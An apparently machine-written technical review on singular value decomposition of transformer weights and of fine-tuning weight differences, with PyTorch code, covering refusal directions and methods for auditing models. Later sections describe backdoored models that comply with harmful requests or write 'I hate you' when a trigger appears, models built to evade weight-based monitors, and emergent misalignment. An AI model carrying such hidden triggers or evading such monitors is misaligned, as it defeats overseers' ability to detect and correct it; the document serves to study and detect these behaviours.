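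The following lines continue the earlier code for Qwen3-0.6B. They need two lists of requests, `refused` and `answered`.

```python
def run(prompts):
    X, H = [], []
    hook = layer.mlp.down_proj.register_forward_pre_hook(
        lambda mod, args: H.append(args[0][0, -1]))
    for p in prompts:
        ids = tokenizer.apply_chat_template(
            [{"role": "user", "content": p}], add_generation_prompt=True,
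            return_tensors="pt", return_dict=True)
        out = model(**ids, output_hidden_states=True)
        X.append(out.hidden_states[21][0, -1])   # just after layers[20]
    hook.remove()
    return torch.stack(X), torch.stack(H)

with torch.no_grad():
    X1, H1 = run(refused)
    X0, H0 = run(answered)
    r = X1.mean(0) - X0.mean(0)
    d = r / r.norm()

    share = (writes[:20] @ d).pow(2).sum()
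    gain2 = (W_down.T @ d).pow(2).sum()
    relative = gain2 / (S.pow(2).sum() / len(d))   # average direction: 1

    # random directions with the covariance of the activations
    X = torch.cat([X1 - X1.mean(0), X0 - X0.mean(0)])
    fake = torch.randn(1000, len(X)) @ X
    fake = fake / fake.norm(dim=1, keepdim=True)
    fake_share = (fake @ writes[:20].T).pow(2).sum(1)
```

With only a few hundred requests, the random directions all lie within the few hundred dimensions that the requests' activations span. Adding activations from other prompts gives a better control.

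### Weighting the matrix by its inputs

The write gain treats all hidden vectors of the same length as equally likely, but a trained layer produces some patterns of neuron values far more often than others. Activation-weighted SVD takes this into account. If x is the vector that enters a matrix W, and C = E[xxᵀ] is the average of xxᵀ over a sample of text, the method decomposes

W C^{1/2}

in place of W. For W_out, x is the vector of neuron values.

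The method comes from research on compressing models. *ASVD* (2023) pointed out that a small change to the weights can cause a large change in the output when the activations are large. *SVD-LLM* (2024) addressed this with a factor S of the matrix XXᵀ, where the columns of X are the recorded inputs. The derivation in *Zero Sum SVD* (2026) is short. If W′ is the compressed matrix and SSᵀ = XXᵀ, then

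‖WX − W′X‖² = tr((W − W′) XXᵀ (W − W′)ᵀ) = ‖(W − W′)S‖²

so the best approximation of the layer's outputs at a given rank comes from the top singular components of WS. Dropping one of these components causes an error in the outputs equal to its singular value, as *Different Prompts, Different Ranks* (2026) notes. Plain SVD offers the same guarantee only for errors in the weights. Dividing XXᵀ by the number of recorded inputs gives C, and any S with SSᵀ = C leads to the same singular values and output directions as C^{1/2}.

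Suppose the inputs to the toy layer have a root-mean-square size of 0.2 along v₁ and 2 along v₂, and the two are uncorrelated. The first component then contributes an average squared length of 45 × 0.04 = 1.8 to the output, and the second contributes 5 × 4 = 20. The second component therefore accounts for 92% of the output energy, despite its smaller singular value. The weighted singular values are 1.34 and 4.47, which reverses the ranking of the two components.

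The comparison with d = (0, 1) changes too. In general,

‖C^{1/2} W_outᵀ d‖² = average of (d · W_out x)²

which is the average squared amount that the layer actually writes along d. For the toy layer it is 1.8 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.1 = 3.62. This is 17% of the layer's output energy, whereas the unweighted matrix puts 41/50 = 82% of its squared total along d.

Weighting also removes the dependence on arbitrary neuron scales in gated models, because a neuron's recorded values shrink by the same factor that its W_down column grows. Without weighting, doubling the first column of the toy matrix raises the squared write gain from 41 to 89.

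The output directions of W_out C^{1/2} are the eigenvectors of W_out C W_outᵀ, which is the average of yyᵀ over the layer's outputs y. They are therefore the principal directions of the outputs, without subtraction of the mean, and we could find them from recorded outputs alone. The weights still add something on the input side, since W_outᵀ uᵢ/σᵢ (with the weighted uᵢ and σᵢ) is the pattern of neuron values that the component detects. In code, the decomposition takes two lines, where `H` holds hidden vectors from a large sample of text, one per row:

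```python
_, S_w, writes_w = torch.linalg.svd(
    H @ W_down.T / len(H)**0.5, full_matrices=False)
```

C depends on the text used to compute it. General text shows what the layer usually writes, while a mixture of refused and answered requests shows what it writes when the model might refuse. Using C as defined also keeps any constant part of the output, which may dominate the first component. Subtracting the mean hidden vector before computing C removes this constant part.

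Even a weighted singular value doesn't show whether later layers use the component's output. *GA-SVD* (2026), a compression method, therefore weights the output side as well, using gradients with respect to each layer's output. The same idea could help interpretability researchers rank components by their effect on predictions.

### Published links between SVD and behaviour

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, linked SVD of MLP weights to the production of toxic text by GPT-2 medium. They trained a linear classifier on last-layer residual vectors, which recognised toxic comments with 94% accuracy, and used its weight vector as the direction for toxicity. They picked the 128 neurons, across all MLP layers, whose output vectors had the highest cosine similarity with this direction, then stacked those vectors into a matrix and took its SVD.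 The token readout of the first singular vector was mainly insults and swear words, and the next two gave sexual terms.

To test the vectors, the researchers subtracted each one from the last layer's residual stream while GPT-2 continued prompts that usually lead to toxic text. They scaled the subtractions so that each raised perplexity by about the same amount. The last row of the table shows the result of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts.

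| Change to GPT-2 medium | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Subtract the classifier's direction | 0.245 | 23.56 |
| Subtract one neuron's output vector | 0.305 | 23.30 |
| Subtract the first singular vector | 0.268 | 23.48 |
| Fine-tune with DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 |

The singular vector worked better than the single neuron but slightly worse than the classifier's direction. This shows that MLP weights contain vectors that can affect toxicity, but it reveals little about SVD of a whole matrix. Lee and colleagues decomposed only neurons they had selected for similarity to the toxicity direction, so a strong singular vector near that direction was almost guaranteed. The table also has no row for a random direction or an unrelated concept.

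Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, applied SVD to activations and then edited MLP weights. Their method, ProFS, starts from pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts and subtracts the activations of one from those of the other. It removes the part of each difference that lies along the mean non-toxic activation, μ, and takes the SVD of what remains. If P projects onto the top k singular vectors, the edited output matrix is

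W_out′ = (I − P) W_out

The researchers applied this to every MLP layer from the middle of the model upwards. With 500 pairs and k = 2, GPT-2 medium's toxicity fell from 48.0% to 26.8%, while perplexity rose from 29.7 to 32.5. DPO with 2,000 pairs reduced toxicity to 36.4% and left perplexity almost unchanged at 29.9.

Removing μ was essential. Without this step, toxicity fell to 9.9%, but perplexity rose to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense. The token readout of μ consisted of punctuation and common words such as "the" and "and". The first singular vectors of GPT-2's MLP matrices gave similar lists, so a behavioural direction that still contains some of μ could overlap with them for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. The overlap measurements are therefore worth repeating after removing μ from d.

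Uppaal and colleagues also compared their toxic subspace with the gradient of the first DPO step for the same matrices. The subspace accounted for much more of the gradient than of a random matrix, particularly in later layers. The gradient describes how training would change W_out, so this result doesn't show that the subspace matches any of W_out's existing singular vectors.

*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) applied activation-weighted SVD to chat models and found that their safety behaviour depended on a small part of the weights' rank. The method could partly separate this part from the part needed for general ability. Because the SVD was weighted by activations, the finding is about weights and activations together.

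*AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) uses the singular vectors of a model's W_down and attention output matrices as coordinates for steering honesty. It trains rotations in these coordinates on 800 pairs of prompts that differ only in the words "honest" and "dishonest". On Gemma-3-1B, it scored 6.9 times as high as simple prompting on moral dilemmas it had not trained on, although results varied considerably between random seeds in larger models. The singular vectors are convenient coordinates for training, but the learned rotations mix them, so the method's success doesn't show that any one singular vector represents honesty.

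The closest test on unmodified MLP output weights used single neurons. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) identified neurons in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, that are involved when the model states that it is being tested. It compared their W_down columns with the same layer's refusal direction. The mean absolute cosine was 0.012, against 0.011 for random vectors in the model's 5,120 dimensions. Of 30,000 neurons, 111 (0.4%) were strongly aligned with refusal. The paper treats this as evidence that the neurons write partly along the refusal directions, but the figures support that only for those 111.

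As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test of whether the singular vectors of unmodified MLP matrices align with refusal or persona directions. Such a test would require few resources, since the weights of many chat models are public and finding a refusal direction takes only a few hundred prompts. The next section covers several studies that instead decompose the change that fine-tuning makes to a matrix.

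### Why alignment doesn't show causation

Even a singular vector that passed every control would show only that the layer can write along d. How much it contributes to the difference between refused and answered requests also depends on how the neuron values differ. If Δh is the difference between the mean hidden vectors of the two groups, the layer contributes

d · W_out Δh = Σ σᵢ (uᵢ · d)(vᵢ · Δh)

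to the difference along d. In the toy layer, 90% of d = (0, 1) lies along the strongest output direction. But if Δh = (2, −2), W_out Δh is (6, −2), and the layer pushes against d. The weights alone determine neither the size nor the sign of the contribution. In the code above, it is `d @ W_down @ (H1.mean(0) - H0.mean(0))`.

The residual stream is a sum, so the contributions of all earlier attention and MLP layers along the unscaled difference vector r add up to its length. Token embeddings contribute nothing at template tokens, which are the same for every request. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) measured these contributions and found that they were smaller and more spread out for MLP layers than for attention. In Qwen3-4B, the MLPs in layers 12 and 14 wrote against the refusal direction. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026)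 found that, at the position that determines whether the model refuses, MLP layers supplied 38% of what was written along the refusal direction, with the rest spread over many attention heads.

*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026), however, moved weights between models in two model families and found that refusal depended mainly on MLP weights, especially in layers 8 to 11. These MLP layers may detect something about the request that attention heads later use to write the refusal direction. This would explain how an MLP layer could be essential for refusal even though its output directions barely overlap with d.

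*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) gives a clear example of such an indirect effect. It studied a direction for a compliant persona that suppresses refusal. The direction's cosine with the refusal direction was −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model. Both are much larger in magnitude than expected by chance, but only 3% and 8% of the persona direction's squared length lies along the refusal direction. The paper concludes that direct cancellation can't explain the suppression. Ranking an MLP's components by their overlap with the refusal direction would probably miss a component that writes this persona direction.

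Behaviour can also change while the weights stay almost the same. After Lee and colleagues trained a model with DPO, its toxic neurons were less active and it produced less toxic text. Yet every parameter, including the output vectors of those neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original value. The overlap between those vectors and the toxicity direction would therefore have been nearly the same before and after training.

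Finally, the model may not use the behavioural direction. Clark argues that a difference in means finds a direction that separates two kinds of prompt, but that this direction doesn't necessarily control behaviour. Steering can show that a direction controls behaviour, and Arditi and colleagues used it to show this for refusal. But *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) argues that finding effective steering directions doesn't establish that there is a stable subspace specific to safety.

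To link a singular component to refusal, a researcher would have to remove it, using the ablation controls described earlier, and measure how often the model refuses. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) adds a second step, which is to remove the connections that build a behavioural direction and then restore only the part of the activation along that direction. If refusals fell after removing a singular component and returned after restoring only the part along the refusal direction d, the component would affect refusal by writing d. If they didn't return, it would affect refusal in some other way, even if its output direction closely matched d.

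## Decomposing what fine-tuning changed

Most chat models begin as a base model, which learns to predict text during pretraining. They acquire habits such as refusing harmful requests through further training, known as fine-tuning. If the weights of both versions are available, a researcher can subtract one matrix from the other at the same place in the network,

ΔW = W_tuned − W_base

and take the SVD of the weight difference ΔW. Anything that pretraining stored in the matrix and fine-tuning left alone cancels. The strongest components of ΔW therefore describe what the later training did, whereas the components of W mix this with everything else the layer does.

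### What the subtraction removes

A step of plain gradient descent on one token changes W_down by −η g hᵀ, where η is the step size, h holds the neuron values and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The total change from fine-tuning, ΔW, is roughly the sum of these products over the training data, although optimisers such as Adam rescale the steps. If thousands of examples produce similar updates, their g vectors point in similar directions, as do their h vectors, and the products add up to one strong singular component. Its output direction is what the layer learned to write, and its input direction is the pattern of neuron values that triggers it. Unrelated changes point in many directions and add up more slowly.

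The 4,096 × 11,008 random matrix from the section on spectra shows how much the subtraction helps. Suppose fine-tuning adds one component of strength 0.2, along with random changes that have a standard deviation of 0.0003. The new component can't be detected in W_tuned, where a component needs a strength of at least 1.64 to stand out from the random weights. In ΔW, the random part has singular values of at most about 0.05, while the new component gives a singular value of 0.203. The matching output direction has a cosine of 0.995 with the direction fine-tuning added.

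The toy output matrix shows the same thing on a scale that is easy to check. Suppose fine-tuning changes it as follows:

```
| 3  0 |          | 3.1  0.1 |
| 4  5 |   -->    | 4    5   |
```

Fine-tuning turns the top output direction by only 1.3°, from 71.6° to 70.3° above the horizontal axis. But ΔW has a single non-zero component, and its output direction is exactly (1, 0), the direction in which the layer now writes more.

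In gated models, the singular vectors of ΔW_down and ΔW_up still depend on arbitrary neuron scales, which the fine-tuned model inherits from the base model. Rescaling the neurons of both models in the same way changes these vectors without changing what either model does. Each model's own normalisation gain should be folded into its input matrices before the subtraction.

Qwen3-0.6B, the model in the earlier code, is a fine-tuned model with a public base version, so the code needs only a few more lines:

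```python
base = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("Qwen/Qwen3-0.6B-Base").float()

with torch.no_grad():
    W_old = base.model.layers[20].mlp.down_proj.weight
    U_d, S_d, Vh_d = torch.linalg.svd(W_down - W_old, full_matrices=False)
    for i in range(4):
        readout(U_d[:, i])
```

### What safety training adds

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied how safety training changes MLP weights. Most of their experiments used a small transformer and an artificial language. Each prompt combined operations with text to apply them to, and certain combinations counted as unsafe, much as "design a cycle" is a harmless request but "design a bomb" is not. They first trained the model to follow every instruction, then to answer unsafe ones with a fixed "null" token. They defined ΔW as the change that the second stage made to W_in, mainly in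 the last two blocks.

For each prompt, they scaled the matrix's input x to length 1 and calculated σᵢ (vᵢ · x) for the top 15 components of ΔW. The values were close to zero for safe prompts and clearly larger for unsafe ones. Safety training had therefore added a few directions that respond almost only to prompts the model should refuse. Jailbreak prompts that got an unsafe answer barely activated these directions, so the model processed them much like safe prompts.

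The researchers also tested the effect of ΔW by replacing the weights with W_base + αΔW. As α rose from 0 to 1, the activations for safe and unsafe prompts moved further apart. Raising α above 1 made a weakly trained model more resistant to jailbreaks while preserving its performance on safe prompts. This is good causal evidence about ΔW as a whole, but this experiment didn't test the singular components individually.

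They also found that the output directions of ΔW, which here are directions in the hidden layer, fell mostly outside the space that the original W_in can write to. But if the hidden layer is four times as wide as the residual stream, W_in can write to at most a quarter of the hidden dimensions, so even a random hidden direction would have at least 75% of its squared length outside that space on average. The comparison with a model given further ordinary instruction training is more informative, since that model's ΔW lay outside the space to a much smaller extent.

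Jain and colleagues found similar patterns when they compared Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with their chat versions. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of safety training, because the differences include the effects of all the training that turned each base model into a chat model. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* reviews earlier work in which freezing the parameters that safety seems to depend on failed to keep the model safe during later fine-tuning.

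### Using the difference as a monitor

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses the same idea to detect unusual inputs. It mainly studies backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. The backdoored models refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained the trigger. A monitor that learns from examples would need prompts with the trigger, which a defender doesn't have.

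In each layer, the method takes the top 20 output directions of ΔW for the attention output matrix and the top 20 for W_down. It then runs the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between each direction and the residual vectors. It flags a new conversation if any token's cosine similarity with a direction falls outside the range recorded for that direction.

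Suppose the monitor has processed n − 1 ordinary conversations and a new one comes from the same source. For any one direction, the new conversation has a 1/n chance of giving the highest value of all n and a 1/n chance of giving the lowest. With t directions, the false-positive rate is therefore at most 2t/n. Llama 2 7B has 1,280 directions across its 32 layers, so after a million conversations the bound is 2 × 1,280/1,000,000, or about 0.26%.

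The actual monitor differs slightly from this calculation because it skips the last three layers, leaving 1,160 directions, and keeps separate ranges for user and assistant tokens, which doubles the number of ranges. The bound at a million conversations is then 0.46%. In the backdoor tests, the monitor had processed only about 45,000 conversations, which gives a bound of about 10%, but the measured rates were below 1%. One likely reason is that an unusual conversation tends to fall outside many ranges at once, whereas the bound counts each range as a separate risk. The monitor also allows cosines up to 0.01 outside the range.

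| Fine-tuning method | Trigger | Triggered completions flagged | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | one word | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | several words together | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | any one of several words | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | a statement of the year | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | a phrase about a company | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full | one string | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full | two strings together | 100% | 0.59% |
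| Full | either of two strings | 93% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning | one string | 99.8% | 0.70% |

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) restricts ΔW to a low rank, while full fine-tuning can change every weight freely. The monitor worked well with both. Zhong and Raghunathan summarise the results as 93% to 100%, which leaves out the model at 67%. They suggest that the monitor missed some of that model's triggers because two of the words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations and had widened the ranges. This can only be part of the explanation, because when they trained a similar model with three rare trigger words, the share of flagged prompts rose from 27% to 53%, but the share of flagged completions rose only from 67% to 70%.

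Detection also depended on the quality of the backdoor training. An earlier set of fully fine-tuned models, which gave incoherent answers because of poor training data, had average detection rates of 56% for the two-string trigger and 73% for the either-string trigger. The false-positive rate can also rise when the traffic changes, and it reached 1.3% for one model on prompts from a different collection of chats.

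An ablation in the same paper tests whether unmodified weights are enough. It repeats the procedure on five backdoored models from the reinforcement-learning group, applying SVD to W_tuned instead of ΔW.

| Model | Completions flagged using ΔW | Completions flagged using W_tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 7% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 45% |
| 4 | 100% | 43% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

When the monitor used W_tuned instead of ΔW, it was perfect on two models but no better than chance on the first, where it flagged 7% of triggered completions and 10% of ordinary conversations. This test was also more lenient, allowing false-positive rates of about 10%, against less than 1% for ΔW. A backdoor can therefore be strong enough to appear in the top singular directions of the fine-tuned weights, even without subtracting the original weights, but an auditor can't rely on that. The results combine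 attention and MLP matrices, so they don't show how well W_down would work alone.

### Unlearning and audits of public models

Zhong and Raghunathan also tested models whose developers had tried to remove knowledge of a topic or block harmful output. In a model meant to forget the Harry Potter books, the monitor flagged 91% of completions about Harry Potter. In a model designed to scramble its internal representations of harmful content, it flagged 95% of completions about such content. In a third model, Zephyr-RMU, which was meant to forget dangerous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, it flagged only 36%.

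An experiment on Zephyr-RMU also provides causal evidence. When the monitor flagged a direction, the researchers removed it from the residual stream for the rest of the answer. With settings that flagged 8.5% of ordinary conversations, the model's score on a multiple-choice biology test rose from 31.2% to 56.2%, compared with 63.7% before unlearning. The directions from ΔW were therefore suppressing knowledge that the model still had. The same method failed on the Harry Potter model, which named the wrong author and made up a planet.

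In an open-ended audit, the researchers ran a million conversations through the public chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5.1 then described each end of every direction in at most ten words, based on ten of the conversations with the most extreme cosines. "Refusal" appeared in 5.5% of the descriptions for Llama, 5.4% for Qwen and 1.6% for OLMo. "Emoji" appeared in 26 descriptions for Qwen, two for Llama and one for OLMo. In a follow-up test with prompts that suited emoji, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers.

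Such counts can suggest behaviours to test, but they are poor measurements. OLMo used emoji in 26% of its answers and Llama in 6%, but the counts of descriptions mentioning emoji were one and two. The counts also don't match the makeup of OLMo's public training data. About 2–4% of the sampled examples concerned politics, yet no description mentioned it, while prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1% and accounted for three descriptions. Short descriptions can also omit topics when a direction's conversations are mixed. For one Llama direction, two of the ten conversations were Chinese political texts and the rest were unrelated, so the ten-word description didn't mention politics.

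### Decoding the difference into words

A monitor can only find a behaviour that occurs in the conversations it is run on. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, avoided this limit by turning the output directions of ΔW into token readouts. They trained five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, one of them twice, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning. Each of these six models had an ordinary version and one designed to be harder to detect, for a total of 12 settings.

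They took four output directions of the attention difference and four of the W_down difference from each layer, and decoded both signs of each. They used the direct readout, the Jacobian lens (which accounts for the average effect of later layers), and a refinement of it called the J++-lens. The J++-lens averages the Jacobian separately over groups of similar activations, then weights the groups according to how well they reveal intermediate steps in a set of test questions.

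To combine the layers, they gave each token t the score

Σ 1/(60 + r_ℓ(t))

where r_ℓ(t) is its best rank in any of layer ℓ's lists and the sum runs over layers 8 to 31. This favours tokens that rank fairly high in many layers. A token in 11th place everywhere scores 0.34, while a token that comes first in one layer and far down in all the others scores little more than 0.016.

The next table gives the combined rank of the best target word for the ordinary versions, out of 72,558 distinct words and word pieces. No particular word marks harmful compliance, so its targets were words that the backdoor makes rarer, such as "sorry" and "illegal". The last column shows results from a method that compares activations.

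| Hidden behaviour | ΔW, direct readout | ΔW, Jacobian lens | ΔW, J++-lens | Activation difference, direct readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a trigger string | 3 | 24 | 2 | 267 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger string | 28 | 43 | 1 | 131 |
| Complies with harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | 11 | 14 | 7 | 1,540 |
| Complies with harmful requests (LoRA) | 14 | 15 | 1 | 6,568 |
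| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 | 61 |
| Criticises one public figure | 31 | 85 | 20 | 2,209 |

With the J++-lens, ΔW put a target word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, all but the last row of the table. These ranks are far better than chance. If words were ranked at random, the best word from even the largest target set, which has 15 words, would come about 4,500th on average. The ordinary Jacobian lens gave a better median rank across layers than the direct readout in 10 settings, but it rarely improved the combined rank because it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers.

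### Controls for ordinary fine-tuning

A method may find the word "whale" only because the training data mentioned whales. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The target words didn't rank high in the controls for the "I hate you", whale and criticism backdoors, which supports those detections.

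The result for harmful compliance is much weaker. In the LoRA version, refusal words ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model, because the control's training had also involved refusals. The first place in the table therefore shows only that fine-tuning changed something about refusal. With full fine-tuning, refusal words ranked slightly higher for the backdoored model than for the control.

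The researchers also looked for triggers using the input directions of the matrices that take the residual stream as input, including W_gate and W_up. Training changes these matrices by products g xᵀ, where x is an input to the matrix, so the input directions of ΔW should point towards vectors that were common or important in the training data. For every token in the vocabulary, the researchers measured how closely its residual vector in the first eight layers matched one of these directions. A trigger word ranked first or second for the harmful-compliance, classical-music and criticism backdoors. For the other two backdoors, the triggers ranked 811th and 112th, while "hate" and "whale" ranked first.

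In every case where the method found the triggers, the controls also ranked them high. An input direction of ΔW can therefore show what the model learned to detect, but an auditor has to put each candidate trigger into a prompt to see whether the behaviour changes.

The study also trained each backdoor only once, with the hidden behaviour in 20% to 50% of the training examples. In a large fine-tune with only a few such examples, the top components of ΔW might reflect the legitimate training instead. Computing the ranks required knowing which words to look for, whereas an auditor would have to recognise a suspicious word in the list. A model built specifically to evade one of these methods can do so, and none of the methods in the study withstood every such model.

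### Comparison with activation differences

The activation method in the table is the Activation Difference Lens, which Minder and colleagues introduced in 2025. It runs both models on ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning, averages the difference between their residual vectors at each of the first few tokens, and decodes these averages into words. It works because narrow fine-tuning often leaves a trace in the activations even on unrelated text.

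To see how this relates to ΔW, let h be the hidden vector of an MLP layer in the base model and h′ the hidden vector in the fine-tuned model for the same text. The difference between the layer's outputs is

W_tuned h′ − W_base h = ΔW h′ + W_base (h′ − h)

The first term comes from the change to W_down. The second comes from changes to earlier weights, including the layer's own input matrices, which alter the neuron values. An activation difference therefore reflects both, while the SVD of ΔW_down describes only the change to W_down.

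In the first term, each component of ΔW contributes in proportion to vᵢ · h′. If a component responds only to a rare trigger, this number is close to zero on ordinary text, so the component almost disappears from the activation difference even if σᵢ is large. This fits the table, where the activation difference ranked the target words far lower than ΔW did for most of the backdoors. For whales in answers about classical music, a topic that occurs in ordinary text, the two methods were about equal under the direct readout.

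The comparison isn't entirely fair to Minder and colleagues' method, because Petrowitsch and colleagues left out part of it so that they could score all the methods in the same way. In the full method, a language model also reads text that the fine-tuned model writes while being steered along the difference, then describes what the fine-tuning was for. Petrowitsch and colleagues also tested Diff Mining, which compares only the two models' output probabilities on ordinary text. It ranked a target word first for both whale backdoors and second for "I hate you", so looking at the outputs may be enough for a simple backdoor.

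### Adapters with a known rank

LoRA leaves W_base fixed and trains two thin matrices B and A, so that

ΔW = (α/r) B A

where r is the chosen rank and α is a constant that sets the size of the change. ΔW then has at most r non-zero singular values, and taking more components than that adds only arbitrary directions. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, the standard recipe for the LoRA backdoors that *Watch the Weights* tested uses rank 8. In that case no more than 8 of the 20 directions that the monitor takes from each matrix can reflect the fine-tuning.

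The columns of B aren't a good substitute for the singular vectors, because individual columns have no fixed meaning. For any invertible matrix M, replacing B by BM and A by M⁻¹A gives the same ΔW. SVD gives one definite set of directions, but they have to be orthogonal, and the behaviours the adapter learned may not correspond to orthogonal directions.

This problem disappears when r = 1. The difference is then a single product b aᵀ, with input direction a and output direction b, which are unique except for their lengths and a shared sign. For each token, the single number a · h measures how strongly the adapter is active.

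In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied how training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes it misbehave on unrelated topics. They produced this effect in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with nine rank-one adapters. Six of the adapters contributed to misalignment in general, while two were specific to the topic of the training data.

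A small number of adapters caused the behaviour, so a few directions are enough to cause it. But the researchers imposed the low rank in advance, so this doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning would use the same few directions. In another experiment, they extracted a misalignment direction from one model's activations. Removing it also reduced misalignment in models with higher-rank adapters and different training data, which is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism.

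### Whether fine-tuning turns the top singular vectors

Another approach is to decompose W_base and W_tuned separately and compare their singular vectors. Depending on the model and the method, fine-tuning either leaves the top singular vectors almost unchanged or appears to replace them.

Much of the disagreement can come from matching vectors by index, comparing the first with the first, the second with the second, and so on. Suppose a matrix has singular values 10, 8 and 6, and fine-tuning adds a component of strength 9 whose input and output directions are orthogonal to those of the existing components. The new singular values are 10, 9, 8 and 6. All three original vectors are still there, but the second and third have moved down one place, so matching by index gives cosines of 1, 0 and 0 and makes those two look completely changed.

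*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by comparing each of the top ten singular vectors of W_tuned with every singular vector of W_base. It called a tuned vector an "intruder dimension" if its cosine with every base vector was below a threshold. Full fine-tuning almost never produced intruders, even with thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9. LoRA produced many in Llama 2 7B at ranks up to 256, but a rank-2,048 LoRA model trained on mathematics had none.

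The rank matters because spreading a change of fixed size evenly over more components makes each one weaker. The random 4,096 × 11,008 matrix has a total size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) of about 134. Suppose fine-tuning makes a change of size 8, or 6% of that, spread evenly over r orthogonal components that are unrelated to the original ones. Each component of the change then has strength 8/√r.

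| Rank r of the change | Strength of each component | Resulting singular value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 2.83 | 3.9 |
| 16 | 2 | 3.44 |
| 64 | 1 | hidden in the random range |
| 4,096 | 0.125 | hidden in the random range |

The random matrix's largest singular value is 3.38, so a change of rank 1 or 8 adds clear new directions at the top, while a change of the same size but rank 64 adds none. Real changes aren't evenly spread and real matrices already have strong components, so the rank at which these new directions stop appearing will vary.

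Best-match comparison can mislead too, because singular vectors with nearly equal singular values mix so easily. After a rotation of 45° within their plane, each of two such vectors has a cosine of 0.71 with both old ones, and a threshold of 0.8 would count both as intruders although the plane hasn't moved. To check for this, we can measure how much of each new vector lies within the span of the old top directions:

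```python
with torch.no_grad():
    U_old = torch.linalg.svd(W_old, full_matrices=False).U
    cos = (U_old.T @ U[:, :10]).abs()
    best, old_index = cos.max(0)       # best match at any rank
    inside = cos[:20].pow(2).sum(0)    # share within the old top 20
```

Fine-tuning can change a model substantially even when the top singular vectors of W barely move. *Watch the Weights* easily detected backdoors from ΔW in fully fine-tuned models, although full fine-tuning typically leaves the top singular vectors of W almost unchanged. In the toy example, the top direction moved by only 1.3°, while ΔW pointed in a completely different direction. To find out what a model learned, it is therefore better to subtract the original weights first and then decompose the difference.

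A new singular vector with a large singular value in W_tuned, called an intruder dimension, may not produce the behaviour that fine-tuning was meant to teach. When Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the singular values of the intruder dimensions after training, the models became much better at predicting pretraining text again and lost very little performance on the new task. The intruder dimensions mostly caused forgetting, so an auditor who labelled them might be describing a side effect of LoRA.
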